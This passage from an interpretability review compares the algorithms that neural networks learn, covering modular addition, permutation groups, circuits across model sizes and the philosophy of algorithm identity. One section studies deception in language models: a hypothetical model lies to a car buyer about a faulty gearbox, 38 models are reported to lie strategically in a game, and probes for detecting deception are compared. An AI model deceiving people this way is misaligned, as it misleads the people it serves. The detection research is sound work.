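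These results cover a minority of the trained networks because they exclude those whose embeddings did not form clean circles. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers passed this filter, and about 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did.

### The two algorithms as causal models

For each circle, the clock has one intermediate variable, the angle of a + b, which takes 59 values when p is 59. The pizza's variable is the midpoint, which takes 1,770 values, one for every pair of numbers regardless of order. Each sum corresponds to 30 midpoints.

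If we only care about the answer, we can merge those thirty midpoints in a pizza with a single circle, since they all lead to the same answer. The merged model has a variable with 59 values, like the clock's. But that variable already contains the answer, so the fact that both algorithms fit this model shows little more than that both solve the task. If the model also has to predict the logits, we can't merge the midpoints, because they have different lengths.

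In the 12-number example, copying the combined value from a run on 10 and 3 into a run on 0 and 1 affects the two algorithms differently. Both pairs sum to 1 modulo 12, so the clock's logit for 1 stays at 1, while the pizza's falls from 0.97 to 0.26. Both algorithms still answer 1, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would not detect the difference.

With several circles, the difference can also change the answer. If we copy the value for one circle from an input with a different sum, the circles support different answers. In a clock, each circle's influence is the same for every input. In a pizza, a circle has more influence when its midpoint is longer, so two swaps between the same pair of sums can produce different answers. The merged model can't predict this because it discards the lengths. Zhong and colleagues tested their account by removing circles, not by swapping values between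 inputs, so they did not check whether this happens.

### A shared algorithm at a coarser level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all run the same abstract algorithm. They define a network's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, not the computation on a single circle. They accept that very different clock and pizza circuits can carry out this strategy, so their claim is compatible with the distinction Zhong and colleagues draw.

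The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets. Each set is a coset, which here means the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a particular number.

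A neuron can respond equally to every number in a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With p = 66 and a frequency of 11, a wave repeats every six numbers, so its value depends only on the remainder after division by 6. With p = 67, the wave only nearly repeats every six numbers. Its value is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers with nearly equal responses an approximate coset. In their algorithm, a network uses a few frequencies, finds approximate cosets containing the answer for each frequency, and adds up the results so that the correct answer gets the largest total.

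As a high-level model, this has one variable per frequency, recording roughly where the answer lies. It keeps the frequencies and the way the network combines them, but drops how the network gets from a and b to each variable. It also drops the length of the pizza's midpoint. To estimate how many frequencies a network needs, the researchers assume that every frequency contributes with the same strength, which gives the logits

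Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies f.

This formula describes the clock algorithm. In the pizza algorithm, the strength of each term also depends on a − b, so the estimate does not directly apply.

By this estimate, the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of p. With one choice of parameters, a network with more than ln(p) frequencies (about 4 for p = 59) has an even chance of separating the right answer clearly from all the others. McCracken and colleagues call the calculation a heuristic and say it isn't clear which parameters describe real networks. But when they trained networks with moduli from 3 to 4,999, a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies well.

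Their main evidence comes from running the network with each neuron's value in the first hidden layer replaced by an approximation, the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. In most of the training settings they tried, all ten networks per setting kept perfect accuracy. For the later layers of transformers, they also had to include waves in a + b.

This intervention replaces a neuron's value with an estimate of the same value on the same input. It shows that the network can work without whatever the waves leave out. It does not test what happens when one high-level variable changes independently of the others, as an interchange intervention would.

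The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is also loose. In the theorem, each remainder leaves several candidates, so finding the answer requires all the remainders. With a prime modulus such as 59, one circle assigns a different point to every answer, and further circles only increase the gap between the best answer and the next. The results on exact cosets are mixed. With p = 66, networks disproportionately used frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, but 100,000 networks without attention did not do so with p = 91.

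An approximate coset can also be very large. When p is 67, a wave with frequency 11 is positive for 33 of the 67 numbers, and all 33 belong to one approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues prove that their neurons activate only on approximate cosets or combinations of them, but they note that the theorem holds for any neuron that computes a wave. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that the neurons compute waves. Approximate cosets also don't divide the numbers into separate groups, as the values of a high-level variable must, because one number can belong to several approximate cosets.

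The shared algorithm still excludes some networks. When a network has one hidden layer and receives each number as a separate input instead of a learned embedding, it uses every available frequency. For p = 59 that is 29 frequencies, far more than a logarithmic rule predicts. So the shared algorithm is more specific than the trivial model, but it doesn't predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong. The distinction between clocks and pizzas does, because errors in a damaged pizza should concentrate on inputs that are far apart on its remaining circles.

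### A disagreement about the same variable

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which has the same two lead authors as the earlier paper, goes further and denies that the clock occurs naturally at all. This directly contradicts Zhong and colleagues, because both groups are describing the vector that reaches the layer after attention. That vector should lie on a circle in a clock and fill a disc in a pizza.

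Their argument starts from neurons that each add a wave in a and a wave in b. They prove that all the neurons with one frequency then depend on one of two sets of coordinates:

- If both waves in each neuron have the same phase, meaning that they peak at the same number, the neurons depend only on (cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)). These points fill a disc, as in the pizza.
- If the phases are independent, the neurons preserve the positions of a and b separately, as (cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb)). These points form a torus, the surface of a ring.

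A clock can't arise under these assumptions, partly because a sum of two waves contains no product, so the argument depends on whether real neurons have this form. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. In both, two dimensions explained over 99 percent of the variation among neurons that shared a frequency, and the points formed a disc.

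They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. The distributions of these inputs were similar for constant and standard attention, with a discrepancy of about 0.03, where 0 means identical. Other networks, which place the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them, formed a torus. Their discrepancy from the first two types was 0.17 to 0.20.

The older measures still separate the two kinds of attention. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity for every combination of inputs and outputs, the discrepancy was 0.78, which they label a very strong difference in their table. For distance irrelevance, it was 0.21. They nevertheless conclude that the two kinds of network are very close under all metrics. Their evidence better supports their other point, that the scores of the two kinds overlap, so neither measure classifies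 every network correctly.

They also report that, with standard attention, some neurons in this layer contain an extra wave in a + b. A clock would produce this term, so its presence suggests that attention does some of the multiplication, though not enough to turn the disc into a circle. The standard network may begin with a sum of vectors, as a pizza does, and later remove most of the effect of distance, which would fit both sets of results. Swapping values between pairs with the same sum, one layer at a time, could test this.

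The evidence about shape doesn't involve interventions, and shape alone doesn't determine which algorithm a network runs. For example, the two middle variables take the same four combinations of values in the equality circuits P and Q, but they record different comparisons in each circuit. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their formulas also specify which input produces each point, but the formulas don't show how later layers use those points.

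Whether the torus and the disc count as the same representation also depends on the level of detail. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put them in the same class, because adding the two halves of the torus's coordinates gives the disc. But the addition loses information, since the inputs (3, 10) and (10, 3) are different points on the torus and the same point on the disc. A high-level model with separate variables for a and b at that layer could therefore fit a network with a torus, but not one with an exact disc. Zhong and colleagues had also found that placing the embeddings end to end produced very different networks, and took this as a sign of how much the architecture matters.

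### Combining permutations

A similar dispute arose over a more general task. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Given two permutations, the network has to output the permutation that results from doing one after the other. The 120 permutations form what mathematicians call a group, as do the numbers from 0 to p − 1 under modular addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks represent each element of the group as a matrix and multiply the matrices. For modular addition, each matrix rotates the plane by an angle, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. The clock is therefore a special case of this algorithm, whose intermediate variables are the matrices for the two inputs and their product.

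*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same set-up for permutations of five and six objects but reached a different conclusion, arguing that the networks use cosets. For five objects, one kind of coset contains the 24 permutations that move a particular object to a particular place. If one permutation moves the object in place 1 to place 3, and the next moves the object in place 3 to place 5, the result is one of the 24 permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 5. Several such facts together identify the answer.

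The two accounts differ in their level of detail. A four-by-four matrix of the kind these networks use takes a different value for each of the 120 permutations, while a variable for one object's destination takes only five values. The matrix determines the destination, so a network could contain both. But the accounts also differ about what the hidden layer does, and McCracken and colleagues treat the coset result as a refutation of the matrix algorithm.

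In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that connects the two explanations. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices rearrange these vectors the same way the permutations rearrange objects. For five objects, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The first permutation's contribution to a neuron then takes only five values, each shared by 24 permutations. These values come from matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues said.

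To score a candidate answer z for the inputs x and y, the circuit adds up one term for every ordered pair of vectors b and b′:

score(z) = −Σ (b · Mb′) · ReLU(u · b − u · b′).

Here u is a fixed learned vector, and M is the matrix that undoes x, applies z and undoes y, in the order that leaves everything unchanged when z is correct. The dot is the dot product, which turns two vectors into a single number. If the five vectors have length 1, this number is 1 for a vector with itself and −1/4 for two different vectors. The ReLU factor is a weight that equals 0 when b and b′ are the same.

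For the correct answer, M leaves every vector in place, so each pair of different vectors adds a quarter of its weight to the score. For a wrong answer, M moves some vectors onto others, and each pair matched this way subtracts its full weight instead. If u gives a different number with each of the five vectors, at least one of those weights is positive, and the correct answer has the highest score. The dependence on M appears only after the network adds up all the terms, so no single neuron needs to contain the product of the two matrices.

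Wu and colleagues credit the coset study with the first causal interventions in this setting, but they tested their own explanation differently. They wrote a program that uses the explanation to build an idealized version of a network, calculates how far the real network can deviate from it, and derives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Trying every input would give the exact accuracy, so the explanation is useful only if the program gets close to that figure with less computation. For permutations of five objects, the program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks.

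Such a guarantee shows that the described structure is enough to produce the correct answers, but not that each intermediate variable has the predicted effect when overwritten. For the other 55 percent of networks, the guarantee was below 95 percent, so the evidence that they use the same circuit is weaker. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account or the coset account alone. One might still exist, but their failure to find it is a practical reason to prefer the more detailed account.

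## Do small and large language models run the same algorithm?

Researchers have compared small and large language models most closely on indirect object identification, where a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Models of different sizes follow the same broad steps but use different components to carry them out, so they count as running the same algorithm if the causal model describes only the steps, but not if it also specifies the components.

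### The same steps in different heads

Much of the work happens in attention heads. Each head looks back over the text and copies information from earlier words to a later position, and each layer has a dozen or more heads side by side. Wang and colleagues described in 2022 how the heads of GPT-2 small solve the task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same steps in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads where the small model has 144:

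- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
- Inhibition heads send a signal against "John" to the end of the sentence.
- Because of that signal, mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise the score of that name.

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to trace these steps backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output with its output from a run on a different sentence, let the change reach only a chosen later part of the network, and measured how much the preference for the right name fell.

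The two models differ in their negative mover heads, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the score of the right name, perhaps to limit the loss when the model makes a mistake. In GPT-2 medium, the one active head of this kind lowers the score of the wrong name, "John", and it affects the result more than any other head.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found the same steps in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Disabling the heads responsible for the final step did more than 70 percent of the damage done by disabling every head that could have contributed to it. For the other steps, the figure was generally above 50 percent. Pythia's negative heads also lower the score of the repeated name. However, the circuit in Pythia 160M lacks the duplicate-token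 heads found in the larger models' circuits. Circuit size also tended to increase with model size, with a correlation of 0.72 on this task.

These findings give different verdicts for different descriptions:

| What the description specifies | GPT-2 small and medium | Pythia 160M and 2.8B | GPT-2 medium and Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | same | same | same |
| Detect the repeat, suppress it, copy the other name | same | same | same |
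| Also which kinds of head detect the repeat | same | different | same |
| Also which name the negative heads suppress | different | same | same |
| Individual heads | different | different | different |

The third and fourth rows each add one detail to the second, and they separate different pairs of networks. So a researcher who wants a more detailed causal model has to say which detail to add. GPT-2 medium is more similar to Pythia than to GPT-2 small with respect to the suppressed name.

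Individual heads can change roles within one model during training. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues saw no matching shift in their measures of the three steps. Different tasks can also share most of their heads. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium uses 25 of the 32 heads from this task to name the colour of an object in a list. If we compared only heads, these two tasks in one model would look more alike than one task in two models.

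Path patching shows which heads influence which other heads, and both groups also checked what the heads attend to and copy. These results are good evidence for the three roles but not a full test of a causal model. A full test would need interchange interventions on the identity of the repeated name, in both a small and a large model.

### Comparing two models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva propose a method called Congruity that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm. It relies on implementations, meaning networks that the same high-level model fits:

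1. Take two implementations of each model's unknown algorithm, usually by changing parts of the model that the task doesn't need. Call them siblings.
2. Run all four networks on the same inputs and record their hidden values.
3. Check whether an implementation of the first model is closer to its sibling than to an implementation of the second. If so, add 1 to the total s.
4. Do the same starting from the second model.
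5. Repeat this n times with new siblings.

The distance between two networks is the error that remains when a linear function predicts the hidden values of one from those of the other, in both directions. This works even if their layers have different sizes. The final score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models run the same algorithm, all four networks come from one set, so the sibling should be closer about half the time, and s/n and congruity should both be about 1. If the algorithms differ, the sibling should almost always be closer, so s/n should be about 2 and congruity about 0. Ten repetitions give 20 comparisons. If the sibling is closer in 14 of them, s/n is 1.4 and congruity is 0.6.

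A weakness of the formula is that the two directions can cancel. Suppose the first model's siblings are very similar, while the second model's are scattered widely around them. Every comparison from the first model then adds 1, and every comparison from the second adds 0. Congruity is a perfect 1, even though the distances distinguish the two models every time.

### What the scores were

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list.

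For each algorithm, they trained 100 transformers with 2 to 6 layers, requiring swaps inside each one to match swaps in the hand-written program. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting. (If the 0.43 includes each algorithm's score against itself, different sorting algorithms score lower than that.)

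This is encouraging, because all six algorithms would count as the same under the trivial model. The intermediate score for sorting also makes sense, because the four algorithms share a first step. They match when the description covers only the sorted list, but not when it includes the check.

Sun and Toneva next tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on indirect object identification. For each model, they made ten implementations by replacing the output of attention heads outside the known circuit with the output from a sentence in which the two names were swapped. They then compared hidden values on 200 sentences.

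| Comparison | Average congruity | Share of comparisons in which the sibling is closer |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and counting | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| Among sorting algorithms | 0.43 | 79% |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.13 | 94% |
| Within the two families | 0.73 and 0.92 | 64% and 54% |

The last column follows from the formula, on the assumption that siblings are closer more often than not.

Sun and Toneva conclude from the scores within families that interpreting Pythia 160M is enough to understand Pythia 2.8B on this task. That is true for the three steps, but anyone who studied only the smaller model would miss the duplicate-token heads in the larger one.

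Two pairs did not follow the pattern. Pythia 160M scored unusually high with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia 410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name-mover heads might be responsible. The negative heads might also explain the first pair's score, since they suppress the repeated name in both of its models, but they don't explain the second pair's.

In a final experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks, predicting the next token of ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. The average score over all tokens was 0.48. Scores were higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence, which depend mainly on grammar, but not for articles and prepositions. Comparing scores within this experiment is informative, but comparing them with scores from other experiments is not. It would be odd to conclude from 0.48 here and 0.43 for two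 sorting algorithms that general word prediction is closer to labelling parts of speech than the sorting algorithms are to each other.

### Which level does Congruity compare?

Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level of detail depends entirely on how researchers build the implementations. They built them very differently in their two main experiments, so the level of detail changed too.

For the lists of numbers, siblings could have different weights and different numbers of layers and heads as long as the same program fitted them, so the level of detail was that of the program. For the language models, siblings had the same weights and differed only in the output of unused heads. This sets a much more detailed level, at which an implementation has to keep all of the original's working heads. Pythia 2.8B runs the same three steps as Pythia 160M, but no change to the unused heads of one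 could produce the other. The method's success on lists of numbers therefore doesn't show that it is reliable for language models.

It also makes the high scores within families surprising. We would expect a copy of Pythia 160M with a few altered heads to be much closer to another such copy than to a model many times larger. The scores could mean that altering the unused heads changes the hidden values a lot, or that the two directions cancelled out. Separate scores for each direction would help distinguish these explanations.

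The cutoff for calling a head unused also affects the result. With a higher cutoff, more heads count as unused, so there are more to alter and siblings are likely to end up further apart. The other model then looks closer by comparison and congruity rises, so the cutoff acts like an error tolerance.

The distance measure could also pick up similarities unrelated to the task. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how models arrange emotions in their hidden values and reports a correlation of 0.919 between Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It attributes the match to their common family, including architecture and training data. Pythia models also share training data, so their hidden values could be similar even if they solved a task differently. Testing Congruity on two models from one family that are known to use different algorithms would show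 how much a shared family affects the result.

### Newer models and other tasks

Another way to compare small and large models is to predict the large model's circuit from the small one's. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) score each component of the small model by its importance to a task. They learn a matrix that converts these scores into scores for the large model's components, then test how well the large model performs with only its highest-scoring components.

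The results were best for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. A matrix trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth averaged 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a random matrix and 0.38 for scores measured directly on the larger model. Some of the correspondence between components therefore carries over from one task to another. However, the direct scores were a weak standard, since on subtraction they did no better than the random matrix.

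For indirect object identification, the transferred scores reached 0.31, but scrambling the small model's scores lowered this only to 0.28. Results were also weaker when the models differed more in size and for Qwen2.5 models. Even a perfect transfer would show only that the important components correspond, because the matrix contains no information about what any component computes.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads one has to disable, starting with the most important, to cause 80 percent of the possible damage to a task:

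| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated random sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |

Pythia 160M could not do the second task. The difference between families is much larger than the difference between sizes. Venkatesh attributes the difference between families to Qwen's form of attention, in which several heads share parts, so disabling a shared part affects all of them. The families were also trained on different data, and Venkatesh accepts that only matched models could isolate the effect of attention.

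The first row is compatible with the finding that larger Pythia models have larger circuits, because a large circuit can still depend on a few heads. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that keeps 80 percent of the performance, while Venkatesh counted the heads whose removal destroys 80 percent of it.

Low counts don't show that the Qwen models share an algorithm either. For indirect object identification, the most important head is in the last layer of the 0.5B model but in the first layer of the two larger ones. These larger models are also most vulnerable in the first layer when they recall facts such as the capital of France. Heads that early may prepare the text for many tasks, so disabling them may reveal little about how the model finds the right name.

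Differences between circuits can be just as misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the text, but the tokens ranged from rare to common. The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most groups kept at least 99 percent of the circuit's performance.

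Even repeated searches with equally common tokens produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules with separate components, and the tests distinguished the rules. They compared inputs to the same model, not models of different sizes. But if one model can yield several circuits for what appears to be a single computation, finding different circuits in a small and a large model is weak evidence that they run different algorithms.

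The test's level of detail also mattered here. The test can keep only the connections that the search selected, or it can keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. The second, looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it kept much more of the network.

### Deception at three levels of detail

The same comparison matters for deception, because findings about crude deception in small models may not apply to more capable ones. Three descriptions, constructed here for illustration, show what "the same deception" could mean:

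| Description | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Incentive model | If a false statement pays, the model makes one |
| Belief model | The model represents the truth and what the listener probably believes, then selects a statement |
| Component model | Particular directions and heads carry out these steps |

Suppose two language models are selling a car with a faulty gearbox, and both tell the buyer that the gearbox is fine. The crude model praises the car whenever it stands to gain. The capable model represents that the gearbox is faulty and that the buyer doesn't know. If the buyer has a mechanic's report describing the fault, the crude model still lies, but the capable one admits the fault.

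If a researcher tests only uninformed buyers, the incentive model will fit both language models. The researcher could tell them apart by copying the variable for the buyer's belief from a run with an informed buyer into a run with an uninformed one. The capable model should then admit the fault, while the crude model has no such variable to copy. A detector developed on the crude model might respond only to the incentive, and would then raise a false alarm when the capable model is honest despite the incentive.

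The broadest evidence concerns only the incentive model, a trivial causal model that requires no more than similar behaviour. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that 38 language models lied strategically in a game designed to encourage lying. This shows that many language models behave alike when lying is rewarded.

### Probes for deception at different sizes

Several groups have trained probes to detect deception from a model's hidden values. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. The models ranged from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Probes did no better than guessing on 1.5-billion-parameter models, but reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models with 7 billion or more, and over 90 percent on a 7-billion-parameter version trained for reasoning.

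This might mean that only larger models represent their own deception, or that the smaller models' responses contained less deception for the probes to detect. The smaller models were worse at the task. An evaluator judged 66.5 percent of responses from the 1.5B Qwen model to be deceptive, compared with 79.2 percent from the 14B model.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports very different results for Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a deceptive response above an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the models answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, probes scored at least 0.998 at every size.

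These probes probably detect the instruction to lie. In 29 to 41 percent of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction. Kumar scored these cases separately for the 4B and 27B models, and the probes did equally well on them. This fits the incentive model, with an instruction in place of an incentive, and is little evidence that a 1B model represents the truth and chooses to contradict it.

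Probes trained on one kind of deception often failed on another. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.854 on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs in the 4B model, but only 0.222 in the 27B model. Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. But the trend is not steady, since probes trained on factual lies scored 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147 on the same kind of answers, from the smallest model to the largest. Scores far below 0.5 are also informative, because reversing a probe that scores 0.147 gives one that scores 0.853. The two kinds of deception may therefore share a direction but have opposite signs along it.

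Another apparent effect of size disappeared with better training data. When the models wrote in unusual styles, such as a pirate's, probes on the 27B model did no better than chance, and larger models seemed more vulnerable. Kumar then added four styles to the probes' training data and tested on four others. The average score was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. As with a learned alignment, a difference between two probes' scores can come from how the probes were trained instead of from the networks.

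These probing studies are relevant to the component model because they look for directions, but they don't show that the network uses those directions. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what was left. They found about 20 directions related to deception in a 3B model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. A single variable that leaves traces in many places could also produce a large count, so these counts can't be read as the number of variables in an algorithm.

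### Beliefs, heads and the missing comparison

The best evidence about the listener's belief comes from work on stories, not deception. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) studies how models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters answer questions about what a character believes. It describes a mechanism that places two copies of a piece of information at different points in the text. One copy later serves as a pointer and the other as an address, so the model can retrieve what is stored there. This makes it plausible that models of these sizes have one variable of the belief model, but it does not show that they use it to decide when to lie. Even the smallest of them is far larger than the models in which researchers usually trace circuits.

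*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) provides causal evidence about the component model, in addition to probe results. The researchers told a Llama model either to answer truthfully or to lie about true and false statements. The model's hidden values were similar under both instructions up to the middle layers, then pointed in opposite directions. That would fit a model that first computes whether a statement is true and later reverses the answer. The effect of patching just 46 attention heads held up reasonably well across prompts and datasets. This evidence covers only instructed lying in a single model.

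In models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, *The Secret Agenda* also examines features, which are directions extracted automatically from a model's hidden values. Features with labels related to deception failed tests of whether they were active during deception and whether changing them altered behaviour. Such labels are therefore not enough to match components between models of different sizes.

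None of these studies tests the same causal model of deception at two model sizes, and no other study is known to do so. The results for indirect object identification are a poor substitute because Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can solve, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Deception that depends on what a listener believes is probably one of these harder tasks.

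## Is there a level at which two algorithms are simply the same?

Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers were asking when two procedures are the same long before anyone compared trained networks. Some thought one level of detail was right for every comparison. Two ways of sorting a list are a good test of that idea, because programmers know both and usually regard them as different algorithms.

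Insertion sort goes through the list from left to right and puts each item in its place among the items it has already sorted. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items.

With four items, insertion sort has the same structure as the circuit R, which takes its inputs one after another. Mergesort has the same structure as P, which works on two pairs and combines the results. Both sort the first two items, so a high-level model whose only intermediate variable is that sorted pair fits both. As long as alignments can group variables but not mix them, a model that also has a variable for the sorted last pair fits only mergesort, because insertion sort places the third item among the first two before it processes the fourth.

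### A chain from mergesort to insertion sort

In a panel discussion on the future of logic, Richard Shore asked for a formal definition of "algorithm" that would determine when two programs express the same one, a problem he called "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition exists.

One of their arguments comes from the way Blass sorts exam papers. He divides the stack into small blocks, puts each block in order by insertion sort, and merges the blocks in pairs until one stack is left. If every block contains a single paper, this is mergesort. If one block contains all the papers, it is insertion sort. With eight papers, there are four versions:

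| Papers per block | Comparisons in the worst case | Sorts papers 3 and 4 as a separate pair | Sorts papers 5 to 8 as a separate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 17 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 19 | no | yes |
| 8 | 28 | no | no |

Each version could reasonably be regarded as the same algorithm as the next, with a different setting. But if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A should be the same as C, so mergesort would be the same algorithm as insertion sort. Avoiding this conclusion requires drawing a line somewhere in the chain, and any place looks arbitrary. This is the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, where no particular grain is the one whose removal stops it being a heap.

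Quicksort, another sorting method, allows much smaller steps. Quicksort programs often leave sections of M or fewer items for insertion sort to finish, and M can be increased by one at a time until insertion sort does all the sorting.

Causal models do draw exact lines in the chain. A model with a variable for papers 3 and 4 in order separates blocks of two from blocks of four, and one with a variable for papers 5 to 8 in order separates blocks of four from blocks of eight. Both lines mark real differences between the procedures, but those differences don't determine which variable to use. Allowing some error brings the original puzzle back. If two networks count as the same when they disagree on at most 5 percent of swaps, the networks at the two ends of a long enough chain of such pairs can disagree on nearly all swaps.

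People also disagree about whether two particular programs run the same algorithm. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others. Textbooks usually present a version that divides and keeps the remainder, while Euclid himself repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. For 3 and 100, the first version takes 2 divisions and the second takes 35 subtractions. Mathematicians tend to call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but a child who can subtract but not divide can carry out only the subtraction version.

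Blass and colleagues argue that even one person's answer to whether two algorithms are the same changes with the purpose. Suppose a program has to apply g to an input and then f to the result. It can store the whole result of g before starting on f, or recompute each character of that result whenever f needs it. Recomputing saves memory but takes longer. When memory and time are plentiful, the difference is an implementation detail, but under strict limits it can decide which program is usable.

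Describing algorithms at the level of a simple machine would not settle these disputes. A Turing machine that writes the number 5 as five marks would most naturally divide by repeated subtraction. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm would then become the same program, which would remove the question of whether they differ without answering it.

### Definitions that draw a line anyway

In *What Is an Algorithm?*, Moschovakis (2000) is more hopeful about finding a definition. He points out that compilers can turn mergesort into many different machines. One sorts the left half first, another sorts the right half first, and a third sorts both at once. We can't define mergesort as whatever the machines that implement it have in common, because we would already need a definition of mergesort to identify those machines.

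He also observes that the usual proof of mergesort's speed ignores such details. The proof shows that sorting n items takes at most about n·log₂(n) comparisons, and it needs only the equation

sort(u) = merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u)),

a rule that leaves lists of one item alone, and a similar equation for merging. Moschovakis therefore identifies an algorithm with a recursor, the mathematical object that such a system of equations defines. Two recursors are the same algorithm if reordering the equations and relabelling their values turns one into the other.

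On this definition, it doesn't matter which half the machine sorts first. Insertion sort has a different equation, in which the machine sorts everything except the last item and then inserts that item, so it should count as a different algorithm. Each block size in Blass's chain also needs its own equations, so the definition seems to count each one as a different algorithm.

Under this strict definition, two very similar programs can count as different algorithms. For example, one program might sort a list twice and merge the two copies, while another sorts it once and merges the result with itself. Their recursors are different, although most programmers would see the second as a tidier version of the first. Moschovakis accepts this and calls the second an optimization. He also says that the theory needs coarser relations to be useful, so his definition gives one precise level without ruling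 out others.

His algorithms also depend on a set of given operations. For mergesort, these include comparing two items and removing the first item of a list. If we added "sort" to the given operations, a single step could sort any list, as in the trivial model.

In *Algorithms vs. Machines*, Blass and Gurevich dispute Moschovakis's claim that machines can't represent mergesort properly. They describe mergesort with distributed abstract state machines, a formalism for several processes that work together, and say that this captures it at its natural level. So one can believe that an algorithm has a natural level of description and still doubt that a single rule can decide when any two programs express the same algorithm.

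In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2010), Yanofsky defines an algorithm as a set of programs and compares this to Frege's definition of the number 42 as the collection of all sets with 42 members. His rules determine which changes to a program leave the algorithm the same. For example, one can swap two unrelated steps, or move the last round of a loop to just after the loop. He presents mergesort and insertion sort as clearly different algorithms but doesn't derive the difference from his rules, and he admits that the choice of rules is subjective.

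Blass and colleagues had criticized that subjectivity in an earlier draft. In *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010), Yanofsky responds by studying all the possible choices together. They range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm. For every level in between, he considers the ways of exchanging programs that keep each program within the same algorithm. Coarser levels permit more exchanges, and he proves that the levels correspond exactly to certain groups of exchanges.

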